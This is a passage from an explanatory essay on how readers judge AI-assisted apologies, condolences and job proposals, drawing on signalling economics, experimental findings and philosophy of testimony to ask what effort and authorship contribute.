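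Those figures for personal messages don't include apologies, because Nakano and colleagues grouped the apology letter with persuasive writing, such as a campaign speech and a comment on a news article. But readers' explanations of their ratings suggest that apologies are at least as sensitive. One reader, told that AI accounted for 10% of the apology, wrote that using it "even just a little" made the sincerity doubtful. Other readers accepted small amounts of help, mostly in other kinds of writing. Of the 183 comments that described the AI as a suitable assistant, 68% were about texts for which readers were told the AI's share was below half. Of the 103 comments that complained of missing effort, 75% were about texts with a stated AI share of half or more. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use.

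This design probably exaggerates the changes. Each reader answered the same questions twice, with only the announcement about AI in between, and could easily guess what the researchers were studying. Some readers raised their ratings after hearing that the share was 0%, so the experiment partly measured how readers react to any mention of AI.

The type of help may matter as well as the amount. Glikson and Asscher found in 2023 that apologies written with AI in a multilingual workplace seemed less authentic and made people less willing to forgive. Zhu and Molnar note that the effect was weaker when the AI only translated or corrected grammar. In *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on why AI-written apologies seem less sincere, Lee (2026) gives Glikson and Asscher's explanation that limited help keeps the final wording close to what the person apologising meant. If an employee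 writes "I should have told you about the delay" in Polish and has an AI translate it, the employee has still decided what to apologise for. That is less clear if the employee asks the AI for "a sincere apology to my manager".

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty for messages written either with AI assistance or wholly by AI. There is evidence of a penalty at work too. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* describes a survey of 1,158 US professionals about emails congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The AI's part ranged from light editing to writing most of the text from a short prompt. Managers who used AI also came across as less caring and less confident. Such emails have a mostly social purpose, even though the setting is professional. For news articles, by contrast, Lee cites a review in which the ten studies that isolated the effect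 of disclosing AI use did not consistently find a loss of trust.

### How suspicion reaches messages that people wrote themselves

If readers rarely think of AI, they penalize only senders they know used it. Once they start to suspect it, they may also penalize people who wrote every word themselves. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, the possibility that Alex had used a chatbot lowered readers' impression of Alex from 0.39 to 0.13, and it would have lowered it just as much if Alex had spent an hour writing the email.

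Jakesch and colleagues found an early form of this problem in 2019, before chatbots were in common use. *AI-Mediated Communication* describes three experiments in which readers mistrusted Airbnb hosts whose profiles they believed an AI had written, but only if they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. The researchers named this the "replicant effect", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*, who are hard to tell from real ones.

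Lee describes two preregistered experiments in which Cao and Li, of Shenzhen University and Cardiff Business School, studied what happens from one message to the next. The Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication published them on 8 October 2026. In one, 546 people played an instructor on an education platform who gets an apology from a student. In the other, 561 people played a teacher who gets a thank-you letter. The messages carried a clear sign that AI had been involved, an ambiguous sign or none.

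Any sign of AI made the message seem less sincere, and a clear sign did so more than an ambiguous one. Cao and Li measured the effect with partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that one factor accounts for after setting aside variation due to the experiment's other factors. Signs of AI accounted for 13.8% of this variation for apologies and 8.9% for thanks, which are medium to large effects by the usual conventions in social science.

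Some participants watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation before reading anything. They were more suspicious of the next message too, although it contained no sign of AI, and their suspicion made it seem less sincere. In the experiment on thanks, suspicion also made people less willing to return the kindness. Cao and Li call this a "sequential" replicant effect. Lee links it to the video, so a general reminder that people use AI to write to each other was enough to cause it. The finding doesn't show that one dubious message would by itself make a reader distrust the next.

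That fits with Zhu and Molnar's finding that regular users of AI are no more suspicious than others. Most people know that chatbots can write letters, and using one every day adds little to that knowledge. They become suspicious when something brings the possibility to mind as they read, such as a 90-second video or a question from a researcher. Outside the laboratory, a news story or a friend's confession could have the same effect. Nobody knows how long that would last, and even the video's effect may have worn off by the evening.

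### Why senders keep quiet

Zhu and Molnar's results give senders a clear reason not to disclose that they used AI, since disclosure badly damaged Alex's reputation while silence left it intact. Molnar told Dolan that heavy users can seem more articulate without others thinking less of them "unless they admit that they used AI," and asked why they would.

One possible reason to disclose AI use is that someone else might reveal it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments on AI use at work with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Lee reports that people who disclosed their AI use lost trust, but those exposed by a third party lost the most. Nakano and colleagues note that the loss from disclosure was smaller among people with a favourable view of AI.

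How likely exposure has to be before honesty pays depends on how much worse it is than disclosure. Let S be the impression a sender makes by keeping quiet and getting away with it, D the impression after disclosing, and E the impression after exposure. If the chance of exposure is q, silence leaves a better impression on average as long as

q < (S − D) / (S − E).

In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, the impression score was 0.43 for senders who stayed silent about AI (S) and −0.94 for those who disclosed it (D), a drop of 1.37. They did not measure the score for senders who were exposed (E). Suppose that exposure lowers the score by twice as much as disclosure, or 2.74. Staying silent then gives a better expected score unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. If readers already have AI in mind, S falls to 0.13, and with the same E the threshold falls only to about 44%. Suspicion therefore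 gives senders little extra reason to disclose, because a suspected sender still makes a much better impression than one who has confessed. Disclosure would lower the score less for someone who had only needed help with a few sentences, and that would reduce the threshold further.

People say they value openness about AI use. Lee reports that the 547 participants in Sahebi and colleagues' experiment thought it important to disclose AI use, but gave lower ratings to messages that did. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, describes research in which people preferred open AI use to secret use when they compared the two directly. Recipients can rarely make that comparison. They see either a message that discloses AI use or what looks like an ordinary message, and the ordinary one makes a better impression.

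*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, cites earlier research showing that many workers hide their use of AI because they worry about how others will judge them, especially when the task is sensitive or closely tied to how others assess them personally. Love letters and apologies are among the most personal things people write, so recipients would mind the use of AI most in these messages, and senders have the most reason to hide it.

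### Friends who have known each other for years

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who imagined a situation, read one message and rated a sender they had never met. They had nothing to lose by thinking badly of Alex or John. But Ruth has known Anna for years. She might know that Anna freezes when she has to write about death, and be touched that she sent anything at all. Or she might take the discovery harder than a stranger would, because she had believed every word. Ratings from strangers can't show which reaction is more common.

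People may also be surprised more often when a friend turns out to have used AI than when a stranger does. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 42% of Americans had at some time used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone, but that only 34% of the people close to them had.

The truth is also more likely to come out in a friendship, where people exchange many messages. If each AI-written message had a 2% chance of exposing its sender, and the chances were independent, someone who sent 50 of them would have a 64% chance of being exposed at least once. That is above the 50% threshold in the earlier example, although the risk from each message is far below it. After finding out, the friend might also start to doubt old birthday greetings and condolences. However, a friend can ask for an explanation and get one, which none of the readers in these experiments could do.

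To find out what usually happens, researchers would have to follow real pairs of friends for months after one learned that the other had used AI to write a message. They would need to record whether the two still confided in and helped each other, as well as how sincere the message had seemed on the day. Ratings taken a few minutes after the news may reflect annoyance that a good friend gets over within days, or miss distrust that takes longer to build.

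## Why does it matter that someone spent time and attention?

Several of the people who objected to AI-written messages, including Samuel Lu at Vanderbilt and one of Alex's readers, complained that the sender hadn't taken the time. But it isn't obvious what a reader loses if a good letter took ten seconds to write. Economists have an answer that doesn't depend on sentiment, which is that time can be evidence of something the reader wants to know and can't see.

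### Why a signal has to cost some people more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. All applicants have a reason to say they are productive, so saying it proves nothing. The employer can also see characteristics that applicants cannot change, such as age, and ones they can, such as education. Spence called the changeable ones signals, and recognized that acquiring them can take time and mental strain as well as money.

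In his example, productive applicants are worth 2 to the employer and unproductive ones are worth 1. Education doesn't change this, but it comes more easily to the productive applicants: y units cost them y/2 and cost the others y. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. An unproductive applicant ends up with 2 − y* after getting the education, or with 1 after skipping it. A productive applicant ends up with 2 − y*/2 or with 1. So if

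1 < y* < 2,

only the productive applicants bother with education. The employer then finds that educated workers really are worth 2, and has no reason to change the pay.

The employer can learn from a degree only because education costs unproductive applicants more. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from even a very expensive degree. A *costly signal* is an act that gives evidence of a hidden quality because it costs more for people who lack that quality.

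### The same letter at two prices

The same reasoning applies with care for Ruth in place of productivity. Suppose a good letter of condolence takes 2 units of effort from a caring sender, since the memories come readily and an evening spent thinking about Ruth is not much of a burden. It takes 6 from an indifferent sender. Having Ruth believe that they care is worth 4 units of effort to either sender. The caring sender writes, for a net gain of 4 − 2 = 2, and the indifferent sender doesn't, because writing would mean a net loss of 6 − 4 = 2. Ruth can therefore conclude that whoever wrote to her cares.

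If an LLM cuts the effort of writing to 0.1 for both senders, each gains a net 3.9, so both write. Ruth will eventually notice and think less of letters in general. But even if a letter's benefit to its sender fell to a tenth of what it was, the letter would still be worth sending, because that benefit would be 0.4 and the effort only 0.1.

Real senders don't divide so neatly. Some caring people freeze in front of a blank page, and some indifferent people write well out of habit. Ruth then has to work with probabilities, using Bayes' rule:

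odds of care after a letter = odds before × P(letter | cares) / P(letter | does not care).

Suppose Ruth thinks a new acquaintance is as likely to care about her as not, and then gets a letter from them. If 90% of people who care would write and 20% of those who don't would, the letter multiplies the odds that the acquaintance cares by 4.5, and the probability rises from 50% to about 82%. If LLMs make writing so easy that 95% of people who care and 90% of those who don't would write, the letter multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and the probability rises to about 51%.

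Not receiving a letter still tells Ruth more than receiving one does. When letters were hard to write, not getting one would have lowered her estimate to 11%, whereas now it lowers it to 33%. An acquaintance therefore gains almost nothing by sending a letter but still loses a good deal by not sending one. Someone who writes a letter unaided gets no more credit than anyone else who sends one, unless Ruth can tell how they wrote it.

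### What happened to cover letters

Nobody has records of condolence letters on the scale needed to test this, but websites keep millions of job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses internal data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small online jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out about halfway through this period. In April 2023 the site added its own tool that wrote a proposal with one click, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

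Galdin and Silbert had an LLM score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they engaged with the particular job. They marked down proposals that freelancers had copied almost word for word from earlier ones. They measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on a job post and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

In that period, freelancers who took longer sent better-tailored proposals, even when the researchers compared proposals by the same freelancer. Those who took longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired. Employers acted as though they knew this. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, while more general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone, made no detectable difference. Galdin explained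 in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so a little information beyond the price helps them a lot.

LLMs made the proposals better but less informative. Proposals from the site's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the tool's proposals that took longer scored lower. By 2024 employers valued a one standard deviation higher score only as much as a $15 price cut, and the score no longer predicted how well the job would go. The time a freelancer had spent still did, but employers couldn't see it. Employers may also have read less carefully, because the average number of applications per job had risen from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert tried to account for this by separately analysing only the applications that employers had probably considered.

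The researchers built a model of the market before ChatGPT to find out who loses when proposals stop being informative. In the model, able freelancers can put effort into a proposal more easily. The researchers then simulated the same market with prices and work histories but no proposals. Employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs for doing the job itself, so they couldn't make up for this by charging less. Freelancers as a group lost about 4% of their gains from the market, and those who would have written good proposals lost the most. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

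That simulation assumes that employers learn nothing from proposals, which is more extreme than what had happened in the real market. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million applications on the same site around the launch of its writing tool. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so freelancers who did their own writing also benefited less from tailoring their letters. Employers turned to work histories instead, and the correlation between replies and the site's reputation score rose by 22%. This favours established freelancers over newcomers, however carefully the newcomers write.

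Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, but they followed the market for only five months after the launch and regard this result as preliminary. Those totals could also miss the losses that Galdin and Silbert simulated, because employers can fill the same number of jobs with different people. Cui and colleagues also found that most freelancers sent the tool's draft with little or no change. Freelancers were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer than usual editing. This may be because some of their attention still showed in the text, or because they edited most when a job suited them.

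Other studies mostly support this, though not always strongly. Columbia Business School reports experiments in which generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. In *Labor market signals* (2026), LLMs improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter less. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs valued good human-written letters more.

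Help with writing can also be harmless. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a field experiment in which non-generative writing assistance helped jobseekers get hired more often and at higher wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. Perhaps the assistance fixed mistakes that had made good workers look worse than they were, and left the applicants to decide what to write.

### Evidence that stays expensive

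When letters no longer show who cares, people who do care can look for something that is still harder for the indifferent to do. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models applicants who can offer both written work, which AI makes easier to produce, and evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. In his model, making writing easier can leave society worse off even if employers still identify the able applicants correctly, because those applicants have to produce more to stand out.

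This can happen in the letter example if senders choose how much to write. Each page takes 2 units of effort for a caring sender and 6 for an indifferent one, and the gain is still 4. A caring sender has to write just over two-thirds of a page to make imitation not worthwhile for an indifferent one, which takes about 1.33 units. If AI lowers the effort per page to 1 and 1.5 units, the caring sender needs about 2.67 pages, which take 2.67 units. The caring sender then puts in twice as much effort in total, even though each page takes half as much as before.

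LLMs can now produce extra pages with almost no effort from the writer, so it makes more sense to stop relying on length as a sign of time and attention. A visit is better evidence, because Anna can't use software to spend an hour in Ruth's kitchen. Handwriting and speech are less secure because machines can imitate both. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how fans in 2022 paid $599 each for "hand-signed" copies of a book by Bob Dylan, then compared photographs online and found that the signatures were identical. Dylan had used a machine. He apologised, and the publisher offered refunds.

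Moving from letters to visits would be hard on friends who live abroad or are too ill to travel, and on shy people who can write things they couldn't say aloud. They would be much like the newcomers on Freelancer.com, who wrote good proposals but had no work history to show.

Words that take little effort to write can be reliable too. Spence pointed out that job seekers are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of a signal has to make it credible instead. Anna does have a reputation with Ruth. "I'm here whenever you want company" was always easy to write. Answering the phone at a bad hour is harder, and an LLM doesn't make it any easier. If Anna fails to answer, Ruth will remember. The Czech research group LEVYNA describes an experiment in which cooperative people who had more time to think were more likely to choose cheap signals. Those signals also predicted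 more reliably who would later cooperate in a game about contributing to a common fund.

### Comfort as a forecast

In the letter example, Ruth wanted to know whether the sender cares now. The psychologist Anat Perry proposes in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) that people also use empathy to predict how a relationship will develop. When someone responds with real feeling, the person in trouble expects more closeness and commitment from them. Low-effort, automated or outsourced empathy is a poor basis for such expectations, so people value a response less if they think an AI edited it. Desmond Ong similarly says in the Association for Psychological Science article that empathy between people builds a relationship they can turn to later when they need help.

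Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe proposed a related model of apologies in 2009. An offender who values a relationship has more to gain from repairing it, and will therefore make a sacrifice that other offenders would refuse. In this model, the sacrifice can be the same for everyone. Suppose a proper apology requires a sacrifice of 3 units from any offender. Someone who values the friendship at 5 units will make it, and someone who values it at 1 won't. In Ohtsubo and Watanabe's experiments, people judged an apology more sincere if the offender had sacrificed something to make it.

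Perry's proposal fits the earlier finding that the AI label hardly affected ratings of replies that only showed understanding, but clearly lowered ratings of shared feeling and concern. Real concern for Ruth is a better sign that someone will visit her in March than an accurate description of her grief. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) also reports experiments that varied how much effort people put into telling a story and into responding to it. The effort people thought a human had made strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

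But in most of the experiments on labels, the supposed human was a stranger the reader would never meet again. There was no future closeness to predict, yet people still rated replies higher when they had a human label. Perhaps they were following a habit from ordinary life, where the people who comfort us usually stay around. Researchers could test this by telling some readers that they will work with the writer next week. If people value empathy mainly as a sign of future closeness, the AI label should lower ratings more among those readers than among readers who expect no further contact.

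### Effort that earns nothing

People also use effort to judge how good a thing is. In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues named this the *effort heuristic*. They showed people a poem and told some that it had taken 4 hours to write and others that it had taken 18. The second group thought the poem was better. The researchers found the same with paintings. With medieval armour, the effect was stronger when a blurred picture made quality hard to judge.

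Kruger's readers used the hours to judge the poem, whereas Ruth uses them to judge Anna. When an AI label lowers the ratings of a comforting reply, readers may be making both inferences: that the text is worse and that nobody cared. More recent evidence on effort and AI is thin. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024) surveyed 70 people, mostly students, and 73% said they would pay more for creative work by humans. But they had just answered questions about the importance of human effort, and nobody had to pay.

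Wenger and colleagues found that people saw more effort in the AI's replies, and that people felt more heard when they saw more effort. This is some evidence against the idea that readers value effort because the writer gave something up. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.09 more points of feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 for AI replies. If effort mattered only as a sacrifice, the AI figure should be close to zero, because the AI gave up nothing. Participants may have called a reply effortful because it was detailed and thoughtful. The gap between the two figures could still reflect a sacrifice that only a human can make, but the gap was smaller in the third study, at 0.86 against 0.70, and wasn't statistically reliable in the fourth.

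A sacrifice also has to be directed at the right thing. Suppose Anna tells Ruth she copied the finished letter out forty times before posting it. An indifferent person would hate the copying even more than Anna did, so by Spence's test it is a good signal. But Ruth would probably be more worried than touched. A defender of the signalling account can reply that the copying mostly shows how badly Anna wants Ruth to believe her, which a swindler might want just as much. That is a fair reply, but a simpler difference between the copying and the evening of drafting is that Anna was thinking about Ruth and Daniel while she drafted.

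Ruth therefore seems to value attention that takes effort, rather than effort alone. The employers on Freelancer.com had a similar preference, though for commercial reasons. They rewarded a minute or two of thought about their own job and ignored polished writing that a freelancer could reuse in every application.

### If Ruth needs no evidence

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour separate three reasons for valuing the work behind a text. The work can be evidence about the writer, it can change the writer, or it can be part of what makes the text what it is, just as a Dylan autograph has to be signed by Dylan. They point out that people could share a practice without agreeing on why, because the same work served all three purposes. Once software can produce the words without the work, people have to decide which purpose they care about.

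The evening Anna spends writing could change her in ways that help Ruth. Suppose she writes "at least he isn't suffering any more", sees that Ruth would hate it, and crosses it out. An LLM might also have avoided the phrase, but then Anna wouldn't have learned that it would hurt Ruth, and might say it to her the following week. Ruth benefits from the crossed-out line even though she never sees it, so the benefit can't come from its being evidence.

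The probabilities give another reason to think that letters matter as more than evidence of care. Suppose Ruth is already 95% sure that Anna cares. With the earlier figures, a letter raises this to about 98.8% if letters are hard to write and to about 95.3% if they are easy, a difference of less than four points. For the new acquaintance, the difference was about 30 points. If letters mattered only as evidence of care, Ruth should mind much more about how the acquaintance wrote than about how Anna did, but most people would surely mind more about the old friend.

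A defender of the evidence view can answer that Anna's letter contains other news. It shows which memories of Daniel have stayed with her, and that she is thinking of Ruth this week. Even people who are sure a friend cares like to hear it again. This probably accounts for a good part of the letter's value, but it doesn't explain why some participants in Rubin and colleagues' experiments waited for a human who would read their words but not reply. They received no signal from the reader and could expect nothing from that person later, so they were probably not looking for evidence of care.

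The two views also differ on whether Anna's evening was a waste. In Spence's example, education produces nothing, and the productive applicants would save everything they put into it if employers could see who was productive. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour describe a similar disagreement about the rule that US agencies must give courts detailed reasons for their regulations. On one view, the drafting is an expense that shows how much an agency wants the regulation, while on the other, the rule exists to make the agency think.

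Suppose Anna could send Ruth a letter written by an LLM, with a perfectly reliable certificate that Anna cares, and then go to the cinema. If Ruth wants only evidence that Anna cares, she has lost nothing. If she would still rather Anna had stayed at home for a while and thought about Daniel, she wants the attention itself, which a certificate can't provide.

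## What does an author take responsibility for?

Anna's responsibility for what her letter says is only beginning when Ruth opens it. Suppose the letter also contained the line "One of the nurses told me he slept through his last night." Ruth had gone home to rest that night, so she takes comfort from the line and repeats it to Daniel's children. If they later hear that he had a bad night, Ruth can ask Anna which nurse it was, and Anna can't reasonably dismiss the line as just a sentence in a letter.

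### Assertion as a commitment

On the usual view, to assert something is to put it forward as true. The philosopher Robert Brandom accepts this in *Asserting* (2019), but thinks it needs an explanation of what that involves. In a 1994 book, quoted in Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), he says that a speaker who asserts something authorises other people to assert it too, and takes on a duty to show their own entitlement to the claim if someone challenges it. So Ruth may pass on the line about the nurse, and if Daniel's children doubt it, she may send them to Anna.

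In 1946, J. L. Austin compared saying "I know" to making a promise. If a friend promises to drive me to the station, I can promise to meet someone else's train. Similarly, if a friend tells me "I know the shop is open", I can tell someone else that it is. If it turns out to be shut and my friend spoke carelessly, my friend is partly to blame.

Not every assertion commits the speaker to this much. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, gives the example of a student answering an exam question. The student doesn't expect anyone to rely on the answer, however confident it is.

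### An invitation to trust

Hinchman thinks that telling someone something takes more than asserting it in their presence. On his definition, a speaker tells a hearer that p if, in asserting p, the speaker intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe it by recognising this intention, and the hearer does recognise it. Other information can still outweigh that reason.

His example is a man who plainly needs to know the time. A woman tells him it's noon, and he disregards what she says. She can fairly feel slighted. She would have no such complaint if he had only overheard her telling someone else, or if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post and so doubted the watch rather than her. If he does trust her and she had no reason for what she said, she has misled him, and he can hold that against her.

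Richard Moran similarly argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that a speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of a statement, and that this gives the hearer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Peter Graham illustrates the difference in his review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If a host heads for the fridge, obviously wanting another beer, a guest has evidence that there is beer in it. If the host says there is beer, the guest also has someone to complain to when there isn't. Philosophers call such theories *assurance views* of testimony, and Faulkner's *The Presumption of Assurance* (2021) describes an assurance as something like a guarantee or a promise of truth.

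Their supporters point to a habit that Nickel calls passing the buck. Suppose Frost tells me that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library, and I repeat this to Macy. If Macy challenges me, I don't have to search the shelves, because I can say that Frost told me and leave Frost to defend it. If Frost's words were just evidence I had collected, I would presumably have to defend my conclusion myself.

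Hinchman and Moran disagree about people who overhear. As Graham reads them, Hinchman thinks only the person addressed gets this special reason, while Moran thinks a bystander gets it too but has no right to complain. Graham compares the bystander to a driver who can't enforce the speed limit but can still count on other drivers to respect it because the police enforce it. The dispute matters less for published writing, since Hinchman allows that an author can address all of a journal's readers at once.

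### Words as evidence

The rival view is that hearers should weigh what people say like any other evidence. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, traces this view to David Hume and describes a modern version by Elizabeth Fricker. Fricker thinks a hearer should look for the best explanation of why the speaker said what they said. A friend who reports seeing flying saucers may be joking, mistaken or right. The hearer should believe the report only if the best explanation is that the friend is sincere and competent to judge. On this view, Ruth should believe the line about the nurse because Anna doesn't invent things and a nurse on the ward would know.

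Moran objects that words would make poor evidence. If a detective learns that someone left a footprint on purpose to make her believe something, the footprint becomes weaker evidence, or none at all. Speakers always produce their words on purpose, and usually to make someone believe something, so if words were only evidence, we should distrust all of them.

Graham replies that it depends on why someone left the evidence. A walker who arranges stones in an arrow at a fork in the path does so on purpose, which makes the arrow more useful to the next walker. Graham adds that there is often no better way to find out what people think than to ask them.

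One difficulty for the assurance view is that a guarantee doesn't make a claim true. Nickel uses the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean. His colleagues and doctoral students trusted his data until 2011, when his university found that he had based much of his work on fraud. Stapel had given his word, backed by his training, publications and reputation. His colleagues were entitled to feel betrayed, but their beliefs were still false.

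The two views can share an explanation of why assurances are usually worth having. Speakers who know that others will hold them to a claim take more care over it. Suppose a speaker gains b in standing if a claim proves right and loses k if it proves wrong. A speaker who is confident to degree c, and cares only about standing, will make the claim when

c × b > (1 − c) × k, that is, when c > k / (b + k).

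If a speaker would lose nine times as much by being wrong as they would gain by being right, they have to be more than 90% sure for an assurance to be worth giving. A speaker with nothing to lose will say anything that has some chance of being right. A hearer who knows what the speaker has at stake can therefore treat the assurance as evidence. Stapel's case shows the limit of this, because the possible loss deters only people who expect to be caught.

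So the evidence view can explain much of why accountability helps people believe the right things. It explains less about what Ruth has left when the claim turns out to be false. She then has no evidence worth keeping, but she can still ask Anna for an explanation and perhaps an apology.

### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

For both Brandom and Moran, speakers can be responsible for what they say without believing it. Jennifer Lackey's best-known example, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, is about such a speaker. Stella teaches nine- and ten-year-olds and is a devout creationist. She knows that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, admits that her belief rests on faith, and thinks her job is to teach what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books and preparing careful notes, she tells the class that modern humans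 evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and, it seems, now know it.

Lackey used the example to challenge the principle that a hearer can learn something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. If knowing something requires believing it, Stella doesn't know what the children learn from her. Lackey concludes that we learn from what speakers say rather than from what they believe, a position that Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* calls the "statement view".

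Defenders of the principle now defend a weaker version. Paul Faulkner replies that Stella passes on what the scientists before her knew, so someone in the chain has to know even if the last speaker doesn't. Carter and Nickel answer with a case in which one of three religious physicists observes a particle that their faith rules out, and the other two repeat the experiment and approve the paper. None of them believes the result. Stella reads the paper and chooses to teach it, and her students seem to learn that the particle exists, although nobody in the chain believed it.

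If this is right, then even if an LLM believes nothing, that alone doesn't stop people from learning from what it writes. But Stella is a poor model for LLM text that someone has copied and posted unread. She chose her sources, judged that they supported the claim, and could answer a pupil who asked how anyone knows. Carter and Nickel contrast her with Ian, an eight-year-old whose father has lost his voice. Ian phones an internet provider for him and repeats instructions he doesn't understand. He is closer to relaying a message than to giving testimony of his own, and his father can fix the router only because someone at the provider knew what to do.

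Graham reports that Moran's book distinguishes between two ways of being sincere, which are believing what you say and having the justification you present yourself as having. This explains what Stella gets right, because she has the justification even though she doesn't believe what she says. Someone who posts an LLM's paragraph because it sounds right may believe it without having the justification.

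### TsviBT's argument

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT uses "testimony" more broadly than these philosophers do, to cover whatever a text reveals about its author's thinking.

Readers want the thinking behind the words as well as the claims. An author's wording and order of points show which ideas the author relies on and where those ideas fit badly. TsviBT would rather read a clumsy, even literally false, attempt at a new idea than a smooth LLM version, because a reader can sometimes work out what the author meant. An LLM tends to replace the odd parts with something closer to what others have already written.

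According to the second premise, an author has to stake some reputation on a claim. Readers remember who was right about what, so they may trust one friend on mathematics and another on people. They also need to know where a claim started. TsviBT imagines David deciding whether to shun Alice because Bob calls her a cheat and Carol calls her a liar, but both heard it from Eve. Suppose David starts with a 20% estimate that Alice is dishonest, and a report against her is four times as likely if she is. Two independent reports would raise his estimate to 80%. If Bob and Carol are only repeating Eve, he has just one report, and his estimate should be 50%. Two people who post what the same LLM told them can mislead a reader in the same way, and there may be no person behind the claim to question.

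The third premise, which separated the hired writer's letter from the LLM's, is that a reader must be able to ask the author follow-up questions. TsviBT adds that a reader should be able to come back later and find that the author has thought further.

TsviBT argues that LLM text, as of 2025, meets none of these demands, so people shouldn't share it as though someone had written it. TsviBT also tries to rule out exceptions. If the text contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, they don't know enough to post it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it.

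The premises don't support the conclusion equally well. Only a person's own writing is likely to show how that person thinks. But people can stake their reputations on words they didn't choose and answer questions about those words, as Stella could about a sentence copied from a textbook.

### Replies to the essay

Several readers of the essay objected that text doesn't divide neatly into human and AI writing. Someone may ask an LLM for a single synonym, or spend an afternoon arguing with it over every paragraph. TsviBT partly concedes this, writing that the case against AI writing weakens the more a person changes the text. One example in the comments is a forum post that Buck produced with Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic LLM, and then edited heavily. One commenter worried about its first-person lines, such as one about spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager. Buck then published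 his original draft, which contained those lines word for word. The commenter accepted that the lines were honest and found it hard to say whether the LLM had "generated" the post at all.

Another reader rejected the claim that anyone who has investigated a subject could write something better, because making text readable is a separate skill that many careful investigators lack. This seems right, but it is a better argument for getting help with wording than for handing over the whole text.

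Other readers said they often care only whether a text is true. The commenter who worried about Buck's post compared two imaginary posts. The first disproves the Collatz conjecture, a mathematical claim, with a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily check. The second collects accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If an LLM wrote both, the first would be just as valuable, but the second would be worthless even if no reader could tell that an LLM wrote it.

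A commenter gave the best argument for TsviBT's conclusion, and it doesn't depend on what LLMs are like. Even if LLMs have minds, the commenter wrote, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. Another commenter said that nearly the same would apply to a hired ghostwriter who expanded a rough draft, but that ghostwriters are too expensive for this to have become a common problem. The argument shows that the words were not originally the poster's testimony, but not whether the poster can later make them their own.

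### Does anything investigate behind AI text?

TsviBT's claim that LLM text has no investigating mind behind it was already disputed in 2025. TsviBT wrote in the essay that an LLM won't run experiments, gain new information or correct itself. A commenter replied that GPT-5 wrote code, looked things up and corrected its own mistakes when given a hard enough scientific task. TsviBT answered that "investigation" meant the kind that ends in interesting new concepts.

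AI agents, which are LLM systems that use software tools to work through long tasks, have since made the broad claim untenable. They can carry out investigations, whatever one thinks about whether they have minds. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview spent 60 hours working with one researcher on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures. The model found an attack that two years of expert review had missed and that effectively halved the scheme's key strength.

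The narrower claim about new concepts is also hard to maintain. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

But these examples don't apply to an ordinary paragraph that someone got from a chatbot in five seconds. An AI text may come from 60 hours of failed attempts or from a single quick reply, and it may read equally well either way. A reader therefore has more reason than in 2025 to ask how a text was produced.

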